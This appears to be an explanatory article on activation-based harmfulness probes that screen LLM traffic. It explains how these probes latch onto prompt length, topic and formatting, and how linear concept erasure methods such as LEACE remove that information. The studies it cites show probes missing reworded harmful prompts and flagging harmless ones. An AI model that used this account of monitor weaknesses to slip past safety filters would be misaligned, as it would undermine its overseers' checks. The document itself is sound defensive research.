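# Removing length, topic and formatting information from activations before training a harmfulness probe

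## What a harmfulness probe reads, and why length, topic and formatting mislead it

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to predict whether a request is harmful. To build one, developers run harmful and benign prompts through the model, record the activations, and fit a classifier, usually a linear one, to separate the two groups. These probes take very little compute to run and are often close to perfect on new prompts from the same sources as their training data, but many do far worse on prompts from other sources. One suspected reason is that the harmful and benign training prompts also differ in length, topic or formatting. A classifier that relies on those differences scores well only on prompts where they still hold. One proposed remedy is to remove the information about length, topic or formatting from the activations before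 training the probe.

### The residual stream and the probe's score

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. That running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds two terms to it, one from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network:

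$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. Many probes use only the vector for the prompt's last token, because attention can bring information from all the earlier tokens into it. Others combine scores from all the tokens.

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the vector. If $x$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the score and the resulting probability of harm are

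$$s(x) = w^\top x + b, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

The system flags the prompt when $p$ passes a chosen threshold. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and only the part of $x$ that lies along it affects the score. Training picks whatever direction best separates the labelled examples, and that direction need not represent harm.

Most of the interest in these classifiers comes from how little computation they need. A model already computes its activations while it answers, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier. In the paper's production design, a probe screens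 every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This takes roughly 40 times less computation than running a single large classifier on every exchange, and in a month-long trial on production traffic it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, puts the saving in computation over language-model classifiers at more than 10,000-fold, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

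Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no threshold. But a deployed filter does need one, and most of its traffic is benign, so the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is closer to what an operator cares about. This is the share of harmful prompts caught when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of benign prompts are flagged. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) treats a 1% false-positive rate as the operating point of a deployed guardrail.

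A probe with a high AUROC may still catch only a modest share of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations with potentially serious consequences, a broader target than harmful requests. Their preferred design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On their test datasets, at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The AUROC and the 43% come from different data, so the change of metric doesn't explain the whole contrast between them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter with the probe's rates would catch 430 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a million and raise 9,990 false alarms.

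### How a probe can succeed without reading harm

Suppose a developer has two sets of 1,000 prompts each, one harmful and one benign. Testers wrote the harmful prompts using the same template, a long request followed by a numbered list of points the answer must cover. One of these prompts asks for a guide to forging prescriptions. The benign prompts are short chat messages, such as a request for a cat name.

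Suppose that two coordinates of the activation carry everything relevant. The first, $f$, averages +3 for long prompts with lists and −3 for short chat. The second, $h$, averages +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones. Both have independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Up to a scale factor, the best linear score for separating the two collections is then

$$s = 3f + h$$

A typical harmful training prompt scores 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 and a typical benign one −10. The AUROC is 1.00 to two decimals, and it stays at 1.00 if the developer drops $h$, so the developer can't tell from it whether the probe reads harm at all. A probe that used only $h$ would reach 0.92, and the developer would reject it as the weaker probe.

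Then a user asks, "How do I forge a prescription?" This short, harmful message scores −9 + 1 = −8, far on the benign side. Another user asks for a week of dinners and includes a numbered list of dietary requirements. That request scores 9 − 1 = 8, so the probe flags it as harmful. On a test set full of such prompts, the AUROC drops almost to 0, far below chance, while the discarded probe would still score 0.92. Testing on held-out prompts from the original 2,000 would not have exposed the problem, because every list in them is harmful too.

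Length and list formatting are nuisances in this example, meaning properties of a prompt that the probe should not use as evidence of harm. Topic can also be a nuisance. If many of the harmful prompts concern chemistry and few of the benign ones do, the probe tends to score chemistry homework as more harmful.

### Evidence from *False Sense of Security*

Real probes fail in much the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained harmfulness probes on public datasets and then examined why the probes appeared to succeed. They took at most 500 prompts from each of seven malicious datasets (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, MaliciousInstruct, StrongReject, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions) and four benign ones. Of the benign datasets, Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions, and SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions contain factual questions. The models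 were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Its input was the last layer's activation at the last token.

Probes trained on one malicious and one benign dataset exceeded 98% accuracy on a held-out fifth of the prompts, whichever datasets were paired. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca together with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions and tested them on datasets absent from training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts here, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful prompts caught. Across seven models, the probes missed most of these prompts, catching 0% to 30.5% in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% in AdvBench. On Dolly, a benign dataset, they were right 79% to 95%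 of the time.

Random guessing would catch about half of the harmful prompts, so a probe's failure to learn harmfulness cannot fully explain the lowest detection rates. For every model, probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worse than those trained on BeaverTailsEval. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could therefore have learned to associate instructions with benign prompts. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would produce the same reversal as in the invented lists above.

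A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short word sequences and has no access to the language model, reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on the same-source tests, mostly above 95%. Separating these datasets therefore seems to take little more than vocabulary. The probes may have learned the same cues, but this result doesn't prove it, so Wang and colleagues next changed the prompts.

They had GPT-4o "clean" the malicious prompts by replacing dangerous words with harmless ones of similar sound or form, while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave the cleaned prompts to probes trained on the originals. For probes on Gemma-3-4b-it, with Dolly as the benign set, accuracy fell from 100% on the original AdvBench test to 27.5% on the cleaned prompts.

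The 27.5% accuracy means that the probe still flagged 72.5% of the cleaned prompts, which are harmless and should be classified as "benign". The cleaning experiment therefore measures false alarms, while the tests on unseen datasets show the missed attacks. Some of the paper's wording suggests otherwise, but its later experiment makes sense only if "benign" is the correct answer for cleaned prompts. Across three models, two benign sets and four malicious sets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

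In that later experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing the phrasing and sentence structure but keeping the harmless meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged by probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set, calculated as 100 minus the accuracy Wang and colleagues report.

| Model | Source of prompts | Cleaned, flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased, flagged |
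|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing of a request, and on trigger words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

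The case for instructional patterns would be stronger if the researchers had also paraphrased the original harmful prompts. They paraphrased only harmless ones, and a probe that labeled any phrasing unlike its malicious training set "benign" would do just as well on that test. The extra control would have shown whether the probes miss harmful prompts once they are reworded. The poor results on unseen attacks suggest that they might. The experiment also cannot show how much of the probes' success came from length, because cleaning preserves length by design.

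Changing the probe or the model made little difference. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts, whether they used the first, middle or last layer. Logistic regression and a small neural network also reached only about 23% to 30% accuracy on cleaned prompts, and models without instruction tuning gave similar results. Yet when three of the same language models were asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, they answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, so they can evidently detect harm in these prompts. But a direct question prompts the model to do further computation, so the activation at the last token may not hold that information in a form a linear probe can use.

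### Length and source as shortcuts

Better evidence on length comes from a related task, detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built a baseline from seven numbers, without using the model's activations. Four of the numbers measure how far the conversation has progressed, and three measure the length of the prompt and of the texts the agent reads. On the standard test, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, nearly as good as the probes. Position in the conversation alone gave 0.80 to 0.86, and length accounted for the rest of the score, because an injection makes the text longer.

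Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection. In applications seen in training, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.87, so they did detect something about the attack itself. But at the default threshold, they also flagged a median 80% of the injection-free moments and 98% of harmless notices in the attack's formatting. Adding such cases to the training data as benign examples and changing the classifier lowered these rates to 17% and 11%. This approach doesn't modify the activations, but it requires someone to be able to produce the matching prompts.

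Such shortcuts are often hard to avoid because many harmfulness datasets carry a single label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely benign. Any feature that identifies one of these single-label datasets, such as email formatting, also predicts the label. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The harm probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. He does not conclude that shortcuts caused this gap. Datasets with mixed labels also showed a gap, and disabling the 14 features he had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC.

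### The proposed remedy

Erasure changes the activations without changing the prompts. A developer labels each training prompt for the nuisance (long or short, list or plain text, one topic or another) and uses the labels to estimate the direction along which the activations vary with it. The developer then builds an eraser, a fixed map that deletes that direction from any activation, and trains a new probe on the erased activations. When the probe is used, the same eraser is applied to each incoming prompt's activations before the probe scores them. In the invented example, deleting $f$ alone would leave the new probe only $h$, and its AUROC would be 0.92 on both the original and the reversed prompts. But $f$ is hard to isolate, because in that training data every list is harmful and the label for "list" is identical to the label for "harm".

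## How linear concept erasure works

A nuisance is much easier to isolate when it varies independently of the harm label than in the earlier example, where every list was harmful. Suppose that a developer has equal numbers of long and short prompts, and that half of each group is harmful. Let $y$ be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one, let $z$ be +1 for a long prompt and −1 for a short one, and let the activation have two coordinates:

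$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 2z + \varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Coordinate $x_1$ encodes harm, and $x_2$ encodes length at twice the strength. If a probe scores prompts by $x_1$ alone, the difference in score between a random harmful prompt and a random benign one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

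An eraser for length should delete $x_2$ and leave $x_1$ alone. In a real residual stream, no single coordinate holds length, so the developer has to estimate which direction to remove from labelled prompts. Most methods for doing this come from research on gender bias. Experiments on these methods typically measure how well a linear classifier can still recover gender from vectors that represent words or short biographies.

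### Deleting the difference between two means

The simplest eraser deletes the direction in which the averages of the two groups differ. The developer averages the activations of the long prompts, does the same for the short prompts, and subtracts:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{long}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{short}]$$

If $u$ is this vector scaled to length 1, the eraser is

$$r(x) = x - (u^\top x)\,u$$

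The number $u^\top x$ measures how far the activation extends along $u$, and the subtraction sets it to zero for every prompt. This is an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation to the nearest point with no component along $u$. The two averages differed only along $u$, so they are now equal. In the running example, $\delta$ is (0, 4), and the eraser turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 0)$.

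Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) named this method Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and tested it on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. A single projection stopped a linear classifier from distinguishing male-associated words from female-associated ones.

Earlier researchers also deleted single directions, but they picked them by hand, for example by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". This leaves a lot of gender information behind. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) deleted ten directions, each the difference between the vectors for a pair of words such as "woman" and "man". A linear classifier still recovered the gender association of 80.7% of the words. When they deleted ten directions learned from thousands of labelled words, accuracy fell to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from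 guessing.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The ten learned directions came from iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that *Null It Out* introduced two years before Mean Projection. INLP trains a classifier to predict the nuisance, deletes whatever direction that classifier used, and starts again:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the nuisance from the activations, and take its weight vector $w_1$.
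2. Multiply every activation by $P_1 = I - w_1 w_1^\top / \lVert w_1 \rVert^2$, which deletes the component along $w_1$. The classifier now gives every prompt the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and delete its weight vector $w_2$ in the same way.
4. Continue until no new classifier beats always guessing the more common group. Multiply the projections together to get a single matrix, which is the eraser.

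In iterative nullspace projection, the nullspace is the set of vectors along which a classifier's score does not change. Each new classifier can use only the remaining directions, so its weights are perpendicular to those of all earlier classifiers. The product of the projections is therefore itself a projection. When the nuisance variable is binary, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. They also ran INLP on vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model, for about 393,000 short biographies, each labeled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions. This took 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They trained each classifier on biographies from a single randomly chosen profession, because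 gender can be unreadable across the whole dataset but still readable among, say, the nurses, a problem called conditional leakage.

INLP deletes so many directions because the direction that best predicts a nuisance is generally not the one along which the group means differ. A two-coordinate example from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, makes this visible. Let $t$ be +1 or −1 for one of two topics and $z$ be +1 or −1 for long or short, independently of each other, and let the activation be

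$$x = (t,\; t + z)$$

Length affects only the second coordinate, so the group means differ only along (0, 1). But the best predictor of length subtracts the first coordinate from the second, since $(t + z) - t = z$. Linear regression and a support vector machine would both produce this predictor, whose weight vector is (−1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves $(t + z/2,\; t + z/2)$, in which long prompts still average higher than short ones. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining direction and removes the topic too. Deleting (0, 1) at the start would have left $(t, 0)$, which preserves the topic.

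When used to erase gender from word vectors, INLP had the side effect of raising the correlation between word similarity and human judgements on the SimLex-999 test from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean Projection left it at 0.373, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same gain as INLP by adding random projections after Mean Projection. The improvement evidently came from deleting many dimensions and had little to do with gender, so it doesn't show that INLP is better at erasing gender alone.

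### Adversarial linear erasure

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set out to delete no more directions than necessary. INLP deletes whatever direction the current best classifier uses. Their method, R-LACE, searches for the projection after which even the best classifier does badly. It fixes the number of directions to delete, $k$, and treats the search as a game between a predictor with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$:

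$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_{n} \ell\left(z_n,\; \theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions of the nuisance $z_n$, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that delete $k$ directions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss and $P$ to raise it.

When the loss is squared error and the data have a mean of zero, deleting the cross-covariance between the activations and the nuisance label solves the game exactly. This vector lists the covariance of each activation coordinate with the label. For a binary nuisance, it points in the same direction as the difference between the group means.

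Ravfogel and colleagues did not find such a formula for classification losses like the one used in logistic regression, so they searched for a good projection step by step. The set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore widens the search to every weighted average of the allowed projections. These averages are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The procedure alternates gradient steps on $\theta$ and $P$, moving $P$ back into this set after each step on $P$. In the GloVe experiment, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

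The following results are for the biographies, with BERT's vectors compressed to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Eraser | Directions deleted | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

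R-LACE needed to remove only one direction to keep a classifier from recovering gender, while removing INLP's first direction had almost no effect on how well a classifier could recover it. The damage to profession prediction depends on which directions a method removes as well as how many. When each method removed 100 directions, profession prediction fell by about 2 points with R-LACE and about 7 with INLP.

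Published figures for how many rounds INLP needs differ. Haghighatkhah and colleagues give 10 to 15 rounds for GloVe, but in the R-LACE experiments on GloVe, INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after 20 rounds. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a step-by-step counterpart of the game that R-LACE solves all at once, with both methods aiming for activations from which no linear classifier can predict the nuisance.

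### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues give an exact criterion for successful linear erasure, which they call linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a nuisance if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the nuisance achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The usual losses for linear probes, including those of logistic regression and support vector machines, are convex.

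Linear guardedness is provably equivalent to each of two conditions that are much easier to check: every group has the same mean activation, and the activations have zero cross-covariance with the nuisance.

The link between the two easy conditions is a line of algebra. Recode the nuisance as 1 for long and 0 for short, and let $p$ be the share of long prompts. A derivation by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives

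$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)\,\delta$$

As long as both groups contain prompts, $p(1-p)$ is positive, so the cross-covariance is zero exactly when the difference between the means is zero.

Equal group means imply guardedness because a constant guess then does at least as well as any linear predictor. A linear predictor's average score within a group depends only on the group's mean activation, so groups with equal means have equal average scores. Because the loss is convex, giving every prompt that shared average score does not increase the average loss in any group.

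The converse also holds, because unequal means always give a predictor something to use. Start logistic regression from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero and a predicted probability of $p$ for every prompt. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$$

If the cross-covariance is not zero, a small step along it lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

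Mean Projection works because it makes the group means equal. Belrose and colleagues point out that this guarantees linear guardedness, which the method's inventors had shown only by experiment.

However, the guarantee is about loss, and a classifier can have the same loss as a constant guess and still be more accurate. Suppose ten short prompts have the value 0 in some coordinate, while nine long prompts have the value 1 and a tenth has the value −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression on this coordinate would give it a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 prompts correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised this weakness to outliers and proposed replacing each mean with a multidimensional median, which a few extreme points cannot shift far. This median takes too long to compute in high dimensions, so they recommend using the means in practice.

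### LEACE

Many erasers satisfy these conditions. An eraser of the form $r(x) = Px + b$ produces linear guardedness exactly when $P$ maps the cross-covariance to zero, and $P$ can act on other directions in any way. Replacing every activation with the same vector would qualify, but it would be useless. Of these erasers, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and erased activations.

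Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. $P$ is now an orthogonal projection that keeps only the part of a vector related to the nuisance.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens the activations. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and many coordinates are correlated. Whitening stretches and compresses the space until the activations vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes this. If the activations do not vary at all in some direction, as happens when there are fewer prompts than coordinates, the inverse does not exist, so LEACE uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores that direction.

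LEACE subtracts the mean from the activation, whitens the result and keeps only the component along the whitened cross-covariance. It then converts that component back to the original space and subtracts it from the original activation.

For a single binary nuisance with cross-covariance $c$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

The fraction is a rescaled version of the linear regression estimate of the nuisance label. LEACE estimates the prompt's length from the activation, then shifts the activation along the mean difference by just enough to cancel the estimate. INLP with a regression classifier uses the same estimate but shifts the activation along the classifier's weights, so one round may not equalise the means. Mean Projection also shifts the activation along the mean difference, but it ignores the information in the other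 coordinates about how large the shift should be.

In the topic-and-length example, the estimate of length is the second coordinate minus the first, which recovers $z$ exactly. LEACE subtracts this estimate from the second coordinate, leaving $(t, t)$. The table compares the results.

| Eraser | What remains of $(t,\; t+z)$ | Average squared change | Linear guardedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(t + z/2,\; t + z/2)$ | 0.5 | No |
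| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\; 0)$ | 3 | Yes |
| Mean Projection | $(t,\; 0)$ | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | $(t,\; t)$ | 1 | Yes |

LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning it moves activations onto the remaining subspace at a slant. Erasure only requires removing the cross-covariance direction. This leaves a choice of which subspace the activations land in, and the best choice depends on how the coordinates correlate. Earlier work had assumed that an orthogonal projection must be the least disruptive because it takes each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but that reasoning treats the subspace as fixed. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE's choice minimises the average squared change under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product, so the result does not depend on how one weights the coordinates.

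LEACE's projection has no slant if the activations are already white. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that when activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix, LEACE is exactly the same as removing the component along the mean-difference direction. The activations in the running example aren't white, since the coordinates have variances of 2 and 5, but the coordinates are uncorrelated and only $x_2$ carries length. The cross-covariance is (0, 2), and the estimate of length depends on $x_2$ alone. LEACE therefore also turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 0)$, and a probe trained on the result has an AUROC of 0.92.

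In tests on the BERT biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that, of three methods, only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small change to the vectors. R-LACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster, because it needs only means and covariances, not iterative training.

The same formula works for numeric nuisance variables, such as length in tokens, but with a narrower guarantee that no linear predictor has lower squared error than a constant guess.

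### How many directions a nuisance costs

A binary nuisance costs one direction because two group means differ along a single line. With $k$ categories, such as $k$ topics, the eraser has to bring $k$ means together. Let $\mu_j$ be the mean activation of category $j$ and $p_j$ its share of the prompts. The deviations from the overall mean $\mu$ always balance out:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(\mu_j - \mu) = 0$$

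Any one deviation therefore follows from the other $k-1$, so the $k$ deviations span at most $k-1$ dimensions. They span fewer if the means line up, for example if the means of three topics lie on one line in activation space.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE and INLP by using each to erase information about 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT's activations. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech afterwards better than by always guessing the most common one.

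Erasing a single direction from a residual-stream vector can remove much of the evidence of harm when the nuisance and the harm label are correlated. The number of dimensions erased, whether one or 17 out of thousands, is therefore a poor guide to how much of that evidence is lost.

### Oracle LEACE

LEACE estimates the nuisance from the activation. If the true label is available for every prompt, an even smaller change is possible. The method known as Oracle LEACE moves each group by a fixed amount so that its mean lands on the overall mean. With the nuisance coded as 1 or 0 and $p$ the share of ones,

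$$x' = x - (z - p)\,\delta$$

In the running example, this subtracts 2 from $x_2$ for long prompts and adds 2 for short ones, which leaves $(x_1, \varepsilon_2)$. The average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for LEACE, because this method keeps the noise in $x_2$.

EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can add information about the label to the activation, even as it removes everything a linear predictor could use, because the change it makes depends on the true label. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for three quarters of long prompts and one quarter of short ones, so that a 1 is only weak evidence that a prompt is long. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 for long prompts and adds 0.25 for short ones. Long prompts now have the values −0.25 and 0.75, and short prompts have 0.25 and 1.25. Both groups average 0.5, but the exact value is enough to tell whether a prompt is long or short.

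In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, neural networks trained from scratch on data erased this way often predicted the nuisance better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot have this effect because it applies the same function to every activation without using the label, and such a function cannot add information about the label. A nonlinear model may still recover information that LEACE leaves in place.

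For a harmfulness probe, the oracle version also needs the nuisance label of every incoming prompt. A program can measure length by counting tokens, but identifying the topic would require another classifier, whose mistakes would cause errors in the edited activations.

### What a probe retrained after erasure amounts to

A linear probe trained on erased activations is equivalent to an ordinary linear probe under one restriction. Write the eraser as $r(x) = Px + a$, where $P$ is now the whole matrix that multiplies the activation and $a$ is a constant vector. A probe with weights $v$ on the erased activation gives the score

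$$v^\top r(x) + b = (P^\top v)^\top x + v^\top a + b$$

As a function of the original activation, this is a linear probe with weights $w = P^\top v$ and a different constant. Since the eraser deletes the cross-covariance $c$, we have $Pc = 0$, and therefore

$$w^\top c = v^\top P c = 0$$

Conversely, if $P$ is a projection that deletes only the direction $c$, every weight vector with $w^\top c = 0$ is available to the probe. Training after erasure thus solves the ordinary training problem with one added constraint:

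$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y,\; w^\top x + b)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top c = 0$$

$w^\top c$ is the covariance between the probe's score and the nuisance. For a binary nuisance, such as long versus short prompts, constraining this covariance to zero means that both groups must receive the same average score on the data used to fit the eraser. A nuisance with $k$ categories gives up to $k-1$ such constraints, which together require every category to receive the same average score.

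A developer can fold the eraser into the probe's weights after training, so a deployed linear probe takes no more compute to run than one trained without erasure. Erasure rules out some linear probes and adds none, so it cannot lower the loss that the best linear probe achieves on the training distribution. It can only improve results on prompts outside that distribution, or help a probe trained on limited data generalise better.

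The running example is the neutral case. The cross-covariance is (0, 2), so the constraint forces the weight on $x_2$ to zero. But $x_2$ is independent of harm in this example, so an ordinary probe with enough data would also give it a weight of zero. The AUROC is 0.92 with or without the eraser.

The constraint depends only on the deleted direction, so erasers that delete the same direction lead to the same retrained probe. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves this for any two projections that delete the same subspace. If the loss has a unique minimum and includes no regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small), the retrained probes give identical predictions for every input. Under these conditions, LEACE has no advantage over Mean Projection for a harmfulness probe, even though LEACE changes the activations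 less.

LEACE changes activations less than an orthogonal eraser does, which can matter a great deal when nothing downstream is retrained. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of language models and measured the loss in predicting text, in bits per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal eraser that also removes the full cross-covariance at each layer. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so LEACE's oblique projection may not account for the whole difference. The size of the change would also be a concern for a developer who put an eraser in front of an existing harmfulness probe without retraining the probe.

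Regularisation also breaks the equivalence, because the penalty applies to the weights on the erased activation. In the topic-and-length example, suppose a probe's score should equal $t$. Mean Projection leaves $(t, 0)$, so the probe needs a weight of 1 on the first coordinate, and its squared weights sum to 1. LEACE leaves $(t, t)$, so the probe can put a weight of 0.5 on each coordinate, and its squared weights sum to 0.5. The same score has half the penalty after LEACE, so the two regularised probes will generally differ.

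Most harmfulness probes probably fall under this exception. Support vector machines like those Wang and colleagues trained normally include such a penalty. Logistic regression needs one, or some other way to stop, whenever a linear boundary separates the training prompts perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss, so it has no minimum. Perfect separation is usual with thousands of activation coordinates and perhaps a thousand prompts. The choice between LEACE and Mean Projection can therefore affect a real probe, but only through the strength and form of the penalty, because both erasers leave the same linear information about harm.

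## Defining the nuisance and fitting the eraser on prompt activations

Mean Projection and LEACE both need activations and a nuisance label for each one. A developer who starts from raw prompts has to decide which properties count as nuisances, turn them into numbers, and record the activations that the probe will read. A mistake in any of these steps can leave the nuisance in place, even though the erasure formula is exact.

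### From raw prompts to a trained probe

1. Collect harmful and benign prompts and divide them into four parts, for fitting the eraser, training the probe, choosing settings and final testing. Keep rewordings and translations of a prompt in the same part as the original.
2. Compute the candidate nuisances for every prompt, such as its token count, its topic and whether it contains a list.
3. Train a classifier to predict harm from each nuisance alone, and drop any nuisance that does no better than chance. If a small edit to the text removes the nuisance, make the edit.
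4. Encode the remaining nuisances as columns of numbers, so that prompt $i$ has a row of labels $z_i$.
5. Run the prompts through the model in the same format as in deployment. At each candidate layer, record the vector $x_i$ that the probe will read.
6. On the eraser-fitting part, which has $n$ prompts, compute the mean activation $\mu$, the mean label $\bar z$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the cross-covariance matrix
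$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu)(z_i - \bar z)^\top$$
Each column of $C$ is the cross-covariance with one nuisance column. LEACE uses $C$ and $\Sigma$. The simpler orthogonal eraser needs only perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $C$. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the eraser is $r(x) = x - QQ^\top x$.
7. Apply the eraser to the probe-training part, standardize the erased activations and train the probe on them.
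8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 for each candidate layer, and keep the layer whose probe works best after erasure on the part reserved for choosing settings.
9. Set the threshold on benign prompts. Freeze the eraser, the scaling, the probe and the threshold, then test them on the final part, including a held-out audit for remaining nuisance information.

### Testing whether a nuisance predicts harm

A nuisance is a tempting shortcut when it predicts harm in the training data, and a developer can test this without running the language model. For a yes-or-no nuisance, the AUROC of the nuisance alone is

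$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P(z=1 \mid \text{harmful}) - P(z=1 \mid \text{benign})}{2}$$

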